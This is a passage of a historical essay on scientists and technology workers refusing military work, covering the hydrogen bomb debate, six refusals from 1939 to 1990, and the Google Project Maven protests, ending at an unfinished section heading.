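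The military chiefs told Truman it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb if America did not. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, whom Truman trusted, couldn't see how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. A conversation with Acheson discouraged Oppenheimer so much that he dropped his plan to appeal to the president directly.

On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project in a seven-minute meeting. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. Partly because of this, in March he secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

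Some members of the advisory committee asked whether they should resign. Lilienthal urged them not to, and they stayed, under an order not to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public. A joint resignation would have shown the country how strongly they objected. By staying they kept some influence over the programme, but they also gave supporters of the bomb a reason to accuse them of obstructing it from inside.

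Physicists outside the committee could speak more freely. On 3 February twelve of them, including Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, issued a statement at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York. They called the bomb a means of exterminating whole populations and asked the United States to pledge not to use it first. They did not ask other physicists to refuse to build it. In a poll taken that week, 73 per cent of Americans supported the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, though about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

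### Who joined and who stayed away

Teller now called on physicists to return to the weapons laboratories. He especially wanted Bethe, his wartime chief, and had gone to Ithaca in October 1949 to recruit him. But Bethe then had a long talk with Weisskopf, and they agreed that even if America won a war with hydrogen bombs, they would not want to preserve the world that remained. In February 1950 Bethe wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He said he would take no part in discussions about it, though he might reconsider if war broke out.

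Bradbury also wanted Richard Feynman, whose answer he described as "pretty definitely 'no'". A year later John Wheeler, Feynman's former teacher, invited him to join hydrogen bomb work at Princeton and told him he would make more difference there than anywhere else in the country, but Feynman declined again. Julian Schwinger, at Harvard, would not come "as things stand now", but Bradbury thought he might if Conant indicated it was appropriate.

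Bradbury believed the leading objectors were also keeping other people away. In March 1950 he blamed his difficulties partly on the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf "and others whom they influence". He wrote this while trying to fill posts, four years before the hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, so he had less reason than later witnesses to look for someone to blame. His statement is good evidence that a few eminent people's attitudes affected how many others were willing to work, as Glover's idea of a spiral would predict.

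Some scientists stayed away for reasons other than moral objections. Universities were reluctant to release their best physicists, and secrecy prevented Bradbury from telling candidates how interesting the unsolved problems were. Teller complained that the profession had been on a "honeymoon with mesons", subatomic particles that many physicists were studying. Feynman was planning a year in Brazil, and Galison and Bernstein give no reason for his refusals.

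The Korean War began in June 1950, which met the condition Bethe had set in his letter. Galison and Bernstein write that he and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, although elsewhere they date the start of his consulting to about 1951. He still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible, but he joined the effort when a new design made it look feasible. He had always said he would help if the Soviets might get the bomb first, and he now thought America was in a race it had to win.

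Other scientists changed their minds more often. Fermi supported the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it after Hiroshima, supported it again in 1947, called it evil in 1949 and worked on it in 1950. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it four years later. Galison and Bernstein show that these reversals mostly followed public events, such as the failure of talks on international control and the Soviet atomic test, and finally a workable design. The number of physicists willing to work on the bomb could therefore rise sharply without any increase in pay.

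### The missing idea

In March 1950 Bradbury told the commission that he needed scientists more than engineers, because the design had serious theoretical problems. Deuterium burns only at hundreds of millions of degrees, and it would lose heat too quickly. Adding tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen, would make it easier to ignite, but making tritium took up reactors that could have made material for atomic bombs. During 1950 the estimated amount of tritium needed for each Super rose steeply. Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam then calculated that the burning would probably die out anyway.

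Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that the laboratory's scientists still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. Teller defended the project before the advisory committee that autumn but had no new ideas. He complained that Los Alamos lacked people to do the calculations and to think boldly. In November the commission's new chairman told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean making 100 to 150 fewer atomic bombs.

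Early in 1951 Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with his own work. They proposed using X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density, instead of relying on heat alone. They reported this on 9 March, and by early April Teller had a design for a new type of bomb. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet", and said that scientists who see something like that go ahead and build it, then argue about what to do with it.

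The United States first tested the new design at full scale on 1 November 1952 (Harvard Magazine, *The Early Days of the H-bomb*, 2001). The early tests are easy to confuse because the first Soviet device with a fusion stage was a different kind of weapon.

| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1951 | United States | "George": an atomic bomb ignites a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike": the Ulam and Teller design, in a device the size of a house |
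| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that mixes fission and fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo": a 15-megaton bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

### Did reluctance delay the bomb?

In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the Super. The commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance the following spring. Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given work on the Super his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and America would have had the bomb about four years earlier.

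The three-member hearing board concluded that opposition by Oppenheimer and others had delayed the start of a concerted effort to build the bomb. It said it couldn't determine whether his opposition had slowed the bomb's development, because that depended on technical questions. It did not find that he had urged scientists to stay away from the project, but it thought some might have joined if he had been enthusiastic.

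In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe denied that there had been any delay. He said there had been no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950, and that later calculations had undermined even the optimism of 1949. Bethe (1952) had already argued in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* that the new design resulted from a series of accidents. He thought the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any other scientist to give up, and that hiring more people wouldn't have brought Teller's inspiration sooner, because nobody could have predicted when it would come.

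Teller said that the design grew naturally out of earlier work and that a bigger effort would have produced it years earlier. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents praised his genius while he insisted that his idea was almost inevitable.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. People who refuse to work on something don't usually argue that their refusal had no effect, but by 1954 it was dangerous for a scientist to seem to have delayed the bomb, so those who had refused to work on it had a strong reason to say it made no difference. Bethe was also defending a friend. Teller wanted to show that Los Alamos had neglected his project.

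According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Bethe called radiation implosion "a stroke of genius", yet several Soviet physicists arrived at the same idea about three years later. This resembles Merton's multiple discoveries and is some evidence that the idea was less singular than Bethe claimed. But the Soviet physicists may have learned something from spies or from the American tests. Even if they learned only that such a bomb worked, they would have known that the problem had a solution.

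The refusals of 1950 could have delayed the design of the hydrogen bomb by at most thirteen months, the time between Truman's decision and the report by Ulam and Teller. To save all thirteen, everyone Teller wanted would have had to join on the first day and find the design immediately. The actual delay was probably much shorter, and could have been zero, since nobody knows whether Feynman or Schwinger would have had the crucial idea. Testing the design took another twenty months, but Bethe and Fermi were helping by then, so their earlier refusals can hardly have slowed that stage much.

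Teller's figure of four years concerns the departure of scientists from Los Alamos after the war and the advisory committee's later recommendation that the Super have a low priority. These may have delayed the bomb by years, but most of the people involved were not refusing to work on it. Scientists left for many reasons, and Teller himself left for Chicago. After the new design existed, he spent only two weeks at Los Alamos in the six months from October 1951.

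Teller wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, scientists couldn't prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years". Ulam thought it conceited of a scientist to suppose that his own refusal would make a weapon impossible. Both remarks are consistent with a refusal delaying a weapon without stopping it. Whether that delay would have helped anyone depends on what the Soviets would have done in the meantime.

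### Could the United States have waited?

The physicist Herbert York was the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller had campaigned to create. In his book *The Advisors* (1976) and an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he argued that the United States could safely have followed the advisory committee's recommendation. To test this, he assumed that the United States had followed it and concentrated on better atomic bombs, while the Soviets carried on with the Super regardless.

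Even then, York thought, disaster was very unlikely. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 would have prompted America to start its own programme. If that programme had taken 33 months, as the real one did from Truman's decision to the Mike test, America would have tested a true hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets. Meanwhile, it would have had plenty of powerful atomic bombs. In reality, two weeks after Mike, it tested an atomic bomb about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

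York also thought the Soviets might have needed longer without the Mike test, which showed them that a better design existed. An article about the American and Soviet programmes, republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), similarly argues that American tests gave other countries useful information. If so, American restraint could have slowed the Soviet bomb even without an agreement.

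Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American decision not to build the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and had no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking. But according to the American Institute of Physics, the Soviets had a team studying the hydrogen bomb by June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, with Sakharov in an auxiliary group. So Oppenheimer was probably wrong when he told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the bomb if America didn't.

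Sakharov's view doesn't refute York's argument that waiting was safe, because York assumed that Stalin would go ahead. They disagree about what America stood to gain by waiting. York gave mutual restraint much less than an even chance, but he thought it would have been so valuable that a small risk was worth taking. If Sakharov was right, the chance was close to zero, and the main benefit of waiting would have been to withhold information from Soviet physicists.

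York also based his calculation on dates that Truman did not have. In 1949 Los Alamos had been planning on the Soviets having no atomic bomb until 1952, an estimate that proved three years too late. After that surprise, Truman could reasonably distrust an estimate that the Soviets were also far from a hydrogen bomb. York makes a good case that waiting would have been safe, but a weaker one that Truman should have known this.

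### What the opposition changed, and what it cost

The refusals made the work more awkward to organise. Wheeler went to Los Alamos after some hesitation, but he couldn't persuade enough theorists to join him there. In 1951 he set up a second group at Princeton, called Project Matterhorn B, which the commission paid for. "I have decided to take the work to the men," he explained. Kenneth Ford, who was 26 when he worked there in 1952, recalls in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* (2015) that few senior physicists joined the programme full time. A theory group cost little, though, compared with the one or two hundred million dollars the government expected to spend on developing the bomb.

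The objectors changed policy even less. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the physicists on either side decisively influenced Truman, since he and Acheson were already inclined to build the bomb. Robert Bacher, a former member of the commission, suggested that an open debate might have led to a different decision. The poll figures make this hard to believe, although they also show that many Americans would have welcomed an attempt to reach an agreement first.

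For a short time, some scientists were embarrassed to be associated with the bomb. Harold Urey, a chemist who had publicly supported it in January 1950, was avoiding the subject by April because he didn't want people to call him its father. But no lasting norm against working on it developed, and within about two years Bethe, Fermi and Rabi had all contributed. After the Bravo test, President Eisenhower briefly considered a moratorium on testing because of the international outcry and the damage to America's reputation. The advisory committee had warned of that damage in 1949, but he was responding to the outcry rather than to the committee's warning.

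The advisers suffered professionally for their opposition. Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950, and the Berkeley chemist Wendell Latimer later told the FBI that he had helped defeat him. In 1952 Urey, Latimer and others wrote to Truman to oppose Oppenheimer's reappointment to the advisory committee, and Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would leave it. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge expire that summer.

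At the 1954 hearing, the committee's report became evidence against its chairman, Oppenheimer. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange in which a lawyer read out the report's statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer admitted that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The hearing board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one, officially because of his character and associations. The Energy Secretary vacated the commission's decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

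Many physicists shunned Teller after the hearing because he had testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in hands other than Oppenheimer's.

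## Other refusals of weapons work, 1939 to 1990

In six other cases between 1939 and 1990, scientists refused military work, or later claimed to have done so, in conditions quite unlike those the American physicists faced over the hydrogen bomb. The same four questions apply to each case: who refused, how many refused, who else the state could use, and what happened to the work.

### Heisenberg and the German uranium project

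In September 1939 the German army gathered physicists to study the military uses of nuclear fission. Werner Heisenberg, the country's most famous theorist, became their leading figure. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and historians still argue about whether he was part of the reason.

The journalist Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) popularised the idea that German physicists refused, on grounds of conscience, to give Hitler the bomb. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg deliberately killed the project by exaggerating its difficulties to officials. Much of the case rests on a June 1942 meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg thought a bomb would take years even with full support. The physicists asked for so little money that Speer offered them more, and they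 told him they couldn't use it yet.

The historian Mark Walker gives a less dramatic explanation in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Months before Speer's meeting, army officials had concluded that nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and had stopped treating the project as urgent. On Walker's account, the scientists had given them an honest estimate, similar to the one American scientists gave their own government. But the Americans expected a longer war and had the resources for a huge industrial effort. If Walker is right, Heisenberg didn't refuse to build a bomb, because nobody asked him to.

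Later documents mostly support Walker. In 1945 the British held Heisenberg and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts, which the government released in 1992, show that Heisenberg at first doubted the news from Hiroshima and greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. He took about a week to work out a much better figure, which suggests he had not been hiding the answer for years. Powers thinks he did know and kept it from his colleagues. On the evening of the news, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, replied that he didn't believe it. Another of the ten, Max von Laue, wrote in 1959 that his colleagues had developed this version of events at Farm Hall, and that he had heard nobody there raise an ethical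 point.

Heisenberg had also visited his mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. He later said he had hoped that physicists on both sides might agree not to build the bomb. Bohr remembered the conversation very differently. In unsent draft letters to Heisenberg, which his family released in 2002, Bohr wrote that he had come away convinced that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Bohr began these drafts about sixteen years after the visit, so his memory isn't conclusive either. But when Heisenberg described the project in *Nature* in 1947, he wrote that circumstances had spared German physicists the decision whether to build a bomb, and he did not claim to have refused. Jungk eventually withdrew his account and said he had helped to spread a myth.

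Even if Heisenberg had really refused, the army would still have had willing scientists. The chemist Paul Harteck had written to the army about nuclear explosives in April 1939, and Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, ran a rival group whose reactor experiments did better than Heisenberg's in 1943. Germany had few stronger substitutes mainly because its government had driven many of them out after 1933.

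Heisenberg may still have had a smaller effect. In America, physicists pressed officials to take the bomb seriously, and no German scientist of his standing lobbied as hard. An expert can influence an undecided government just by being unenthusiastic, whatever his reasons. But it is doubtful that more enthusiasm would have moved the German army in 1942, when it was badly short of resources.

### Kapitsa leaves the Soviet project

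Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet bomb project, though not because he objected to the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin set up a committee to build one, headed by Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. Kapitsa, famous for his work on very low temperatures, was one of two physicists on the committee. The other was Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director.

Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in October and again in November, asking to leave. He complained that Beria treated scientists with contempt, and compared him to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought it was a mistake to copy the American project, and wanted Soviet scientists to look for a cheaper route of their own. He did not argue in either letter that atomic weapons are wrong, though admirers have sometimes remembered him as a conscientious objector.

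Stalin released Kapitsa from the Soviet bomb project in December 1945. In August 1946 Kapitsa also lost his institute, and he spent years doing experiments at his country house outside Moscow. Anatoly Aleksandrov took over the institute, which then worked for the bomb project. Kurchatov's team tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet leaders could do without Kapitsa partly because they had chosen to copy the American design, a decision he had criticised. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied a description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how heavily the project drew on this material. With a working design to copy, the team had less need of an original physicist. Kapitsa also could not have organised a joint refusal, because complaining about Beria was dangerous even for one man with Stalin's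 protection.

### Wiener withholds a paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), refused a much smaller request, for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. The request came from a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. In his published reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the only practical use of such missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that after Hiroshima a scientist could no longer regard supplying information as innocent. He also said he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

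Wiener knew his refusal wouldn't keep the paper from the company. The government owned it, and he told the researcher to ask there. He called his protest "pro forma", but he was glad the paper was out of print, because the request let him raise the moral question. He sent the letter to other scientists so they could decide what they would do in his place.

Fenwick (1947) responded almost at once in *Pure Science*, an article for a Trotskyist newspaper, calling Wiener's refusal honourable but of "limited utility". Fenwick argued that nobody can tell in advance which findings will have military uses, so Wiener's principle seemed to require him to suppress all of them. Fenwick also thought that research had become collective and that only big business and the state could pay for it, so one scientist's refusal, though brave, would have little practical effect.

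Two years later, Wiener's refusal to share the paper had even less practical effect. His wartime report on the mathematics of predicting and smoothing a series of measurements came out as an ordinary book in 1949, according to a reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). If this was the paper the company wanted, which seems likely, anyone could now buy it. Withholding finished work is a weak form of refusal, since a single copy from any source fully replaces what was withheld. Wiener's decision not to do further military work deprived the government of more, but no one can say what he would have produced. American missile development continued, and nothing suggests that he slowed it.

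### The Göttingen Eighteen

In 1957 Heisenberg did refuse, publicly and alongside other scientists. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted to arm West Germany's new army with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield. Eighteen leading nuclear scientists objected, including Max Born and six of the ten men from Farm Hall. In their declaration of 12 April, available in English as the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they explained that a single tactical weapon could have much the same effect as the Hiroshima bomb. They asked the country to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily and declared that none of them would help to make, test or use any.

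They had first tried to persuade the government in private. According to the University of Göttingen, they went public after talks with Strauss had failed and Adenauer had made light of the weapons to the press. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the group, calls them a "blocked elite", with great prestige but no representation in government, and finds that they acted together for varied reasons. They weren't pacifists. As The Spectator (1957) noted that month, they accepted that the American bomb had a deterrent effect.

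Nobody was asking these eighteen to join a German bomb programme, though one would have been hard to start against their opposition, because they trained and advised much of the profession. Adenauer had promised in 1954 that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, and he intended to rely on American ones. The substitutes for the eighteen were therefore the American weapons laboratories, which the declaration did not affect.

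*Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the magazine Science for the People, which had long opposed military research, claims that the protest "completely killed" a proposed German bomb project. This is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in September 1957, and the following March parliament voted to equip the army with systems that could carry nuclear weapons, though the warheads stayed in American custody. The nearest thing to a German bomb project was secret talks with France and Italy about producing weapons together. These began after the protest, and Charles de Gaulle ended them when he took power in France in 1958.

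The eighteen scientists may have had more influence on what Germans regarded as acceptable. A large protest movement followed in 1958, and a later government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. But West Germany's allies also strongly opposed a German bomb, so it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed.

### MIT moves its missile laboratory

About fifty MIT faculty members called for a one-day halt to research on 4 March 1969 to protest against the government's misuse of science during the Vietnam War. Researchers who took part spent the day at talks and debates. The halt was too short to deprive the Pentagon of much research, but it drew attention to the military work that MIT itself was running.

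Protesters concentrated on MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, where Charles Stark Draper's engineers had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. The protesters wanted MIT to convert the laboratory to civilian work. Most of its staff wanted to continue their existing work, and the Pentagon was still willing to pay them. In May 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the university would give up the laboratory. It became an independent company in 1973, kept most of its staff, and later designed the guidance system for the Trident missile.

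The government didn't have to replace anybody, because the people who objected and the people who did the work were largely different groups. Protesters got MIT to give up one of its big military laboratories, but the same engineers continued the work under a new employer, and MIT kept its other big military laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory. Someone who cared mainly about the university's integrity could count that as a success, but it achieved nothing for someone who wanted fewer accurate nuclear missiles.

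Protests across American universities in those years may have had more effect, but only for a time. Military funding for academic research fell by 22 per cent in real terms between 1969 and 1970, and by 1975 it was 48 per cent below its 1969 level. Science for the People attributes much of the fall to campus opposition, which led many universities to ban secret research. But Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to funding research with a specific military purpose. This pushed the Pentagon out of basic science but left it free to pay for weapons. Funding grew quickly from 1978, and in 1986 it reached its highest level since at least 1960.

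### The boycott of Star Wars

The largest of the six refusals concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", President Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. He announced the goal in March 1983. The Pentagon later set up an office, led by the astrophysicist James Ionson, to fund university research for it.

In the summer of 1985, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell University, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and signatories were a majority in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signatories included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Physics Today's *Hundreds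 of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the British departments that received a similar pledge had signed it by November 1986. Science for the People later put the worldwide total above 12,000.

Ionson replied that the pledge would have no effect, because most signatories worked in irrelevant fields. A spokesman for the SDI office said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. If all the proposals were good enough to fund, more than 2,700 applicants would have had to withdraw before any of the money went unspent. Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

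Some of those willing people probably disliked the programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, yet 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, which is what most professors would have been paid to do. SDI funding for universities rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 1986, then fell by about a quarter in 1987. The boycott may have contributed to that fall, but Congress may have too.

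The officials' replies were less convincing about the quality of the researchers they could recruit. Ionson had orders to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country, and when many of them declined, he reportedly said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That may be true of routine measurements, but he probably wouldn't have needed to say it if the best people had been applying. General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, dismissed his opponents in 1985 as a few diehards. A year later he admitted that "we're losing a little bit", and said he would have liked to have many of the signatories on his side.

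Ionson told university researchers that their participation would lend SDI prestige and credibility and influence Congress to be more generous. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported in July 1985 that Paul Gray, MIT's president, had publicly objected that his university "will not be so used". In the pledge's text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, the organisers likewise argued that researchers who took the money would give the programme legitimacy just when it was seeking support from Congress. A less distinguished applicant could do a signatory's research but could not give the programme the same legitimacy.

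Professors with other sources of money gave up little by signing the pledge, but staff at government and industrial laboratories had more to lose because they usually had no say in who paid for their work. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories thought that for them the pledge might amount to a promise to resign. He and others instead wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,100 current and former laboratory staff signed it.

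#### Parnas resigns

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had advised the American military for over a decade, resigned in June 1985 from a panel studying the software that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would need to direct a battle. The job paid $1,000 a day, and he had worked on the problem for about two weeks. He had concluded that nobody could trust such software, because no one could test it properly short of a real attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called him the first scientist known to have quit after SDI hired him. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, said he wasn't convinced either way.

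The panel finished its study without Parnas, and that December it reported that the software was feasible if SDI chose a looser design with less central coordination. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Parnas told a congressional committee the same month that the country could never have confidence in the system. He had submitted eight short essays with his resignation to explain his reasons, and newspapers printed extracts. This gave his opponents arguments to answer, whereas Rotblat had been ordered to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Parnas didn't think his own departure would stop SDI, but he argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not work refused to take part.

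Parnas expected to lose his other military contracts and was surprised to keep them. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he described colleagues who knew that Reagan's shield wasn't real but told him the money was good for their laboratories. Their interest in the money helps to explain the 3,000 proposals.

#### Congress and the public

Congress approved $3.5 billion for SDI for fiscal 1987, much less than Reagan had asked for. Physics Today put the request at $5.35 billion. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, put it at $4.8 billion, perhaps because he left out the Energy Department's share. He expected a similar cut for 1988. Kogut claimed that his campaign had convinced many members of Congress.

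The timing makes it hard to give the boycott most of the credit. Congress was already trimming the budget for fiscal 1986 when the pledge was new. In the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits ‘Star Wars,’ Pentagon Says*, Abrahamson blamed those cuts for delays in research and did not mention any shortage of scientists. Scribner attributes the later cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger in Congress over how the administration had reinterpreted a treaty on missile defence. The boycott was one of several sources of technical doubt, along with the laboratory letter and a sceptical 1987 study by the American Physical Society. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott had mattered, and some called it the biggest thing so far in the debate, though one said he couldn't separate its effect from that of other factors. The magazine was sympathetic to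 the boycott, so its account may be too favourable.

Some officials took it seriously enough to threaten reprisals. The director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered an end to all work with scientists who had publicly distanced themselves from SDI, then withdrew the order after heavy criticism.

There is little sign that the public changed its mind. In January 1985, before the pledge existed, 62 per cent of Americans in a CBS News and New York Times poll thought a Star Wars system could work. In November 58 per cent did, and the drop might be sampling error. When Gronlund spoke to nearly 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott. If the boycott influenced policy, it did so through Congress and the scientists Congress listened to.

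SDI never produced the shield Reagan described. The Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a successor agency continued with more modest missile defences.

### What the six cases have in common

| Case | Who refused, and how many | Substitutes | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project, 1939–45 | Heisenberg, according to Jungk and Powers; probably nobody | Rival groups under Diebner and Harteck, but little industrial capacity | Reactor research continued; the army had already given up on a bomb |
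| Soviet bomb, 1945 | Kapitsa, over Beria and the choice of method | Kurchatov's team, Aleksandrov, a stolen American design | Bomb tested in 1949 |
| Missile research, 1947 | Wiener | Government copies of his paper | Continued |
| West German nuclear arms, 1957 | 18 leading nuclear scientists | American weapons laboratories | Army got delivery systems, with warheads in American custody |
| MIT, 1969–73 | Some fifty faculty, with student protesters | The laboratory's existing staff | Moved to a separate company |
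| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | About 6,500 American academics; Parnas | 3,000 proposals, with money for a tenth | Continued on a smaller budget than Reagan wanted |

None of these refusals demonstrably stopped a weapon. The number of people refusing doesn't explain much, since the SDI office still had more applicants than it could fund after 6,500 academics refused, and Stalin still had enough scientists after one physicist left. Whether the government could get what the scientists offered from someone else seems to have mattered more. The SDI office needed respected physicists to vouch for a plan that Congress doubted, and SDI is the only one of the six cases with reasonable evidence that refusal contributed to a change in spending.

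These six cases are a poor basis for concluding that refusal almost never works. Historians remember them because the scientists were famous or the weapons were important, and governments try hardest to replace people on the projects that matter most to them. Four of the six concern nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, and a fifth concerns a defence against both.

Outcomes also affect who is remembered as having refused. If Germany had built a bomb, nobody would now credit Heisenberg with preventing one, though he might have behaved the same way before 1942.

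These six cases are also not independent tests. Heisenberg appears in two of them and MIT in three, because Wiener taught there and its staff helped to circulate the Star Wars pledge. Five of the six took place in the United States or Germany. The cases provide very little evidence about what happens when scientists refuse work that their government could easily do without.

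## Technology workers' protests against military and government contracts, 2018 to 2025

Since 2018, staff at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have objected to government contracts that their employers could often do without, whereas in most of the weapons cases the employer was a state that badly wanted the work. The best-known protest was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google then left. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later helped turn it into one of the American military's most important AI systems.

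### Project Maven

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, founded Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). Its first task was to help analysts get through video from drones used against Islamic State. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, describes five people watching a screen all day and still missing a lot. According to the Department of Defense, Maven's software would label objects in the video, starting with 38 classes.

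Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, wanted Google above all. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first tried DeepMind, which never replied, then the research group Google Brain, and finally Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. According to Lovely, DeepMind's founders had made Google promise in 2014 that no military would use their technology. Manson doesn't say why DeepMind never replied, but if the promise was the reason, it kept DeepMind out of Maven before anyone there had to refuse.

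Google Cloud won the Maven work in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal. Diane Greene, who ran the division, later told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. According to emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and its sales team expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year. One manager called the Pentagon's help with Google's security certification "priceless", and the team also saw Maven as a route into JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

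Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's Project Maven contract with the US military in March 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that staff petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 employees, about 5 per cent of the workforce, signed the petition, and about a dozen resigned. Over 700 academics wrote in support, according to The Intercept (2018). Some of the protesters called themselves the Maven Conscientious Objectors and shared information on an online forum seen by Reuters, whose report Firstpost carried as *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*.

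On 1 June Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ran out in March 2019 (Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google could easily have replaced the dozen people who resigned. It was more likely worried about how many might follow, and *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that it hoped to prevent a rebellion. The contract brought in less than 0.01 per cent of the company's revenue, but the sales team's forecasts suggest that Google was giving up much more than that.

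A week later, Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The principles didn't clearly rule out another Maven, because Google could argue that software that labels objects in video is not a weapon. They also left Google to judge its own compliance.

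### Who took over

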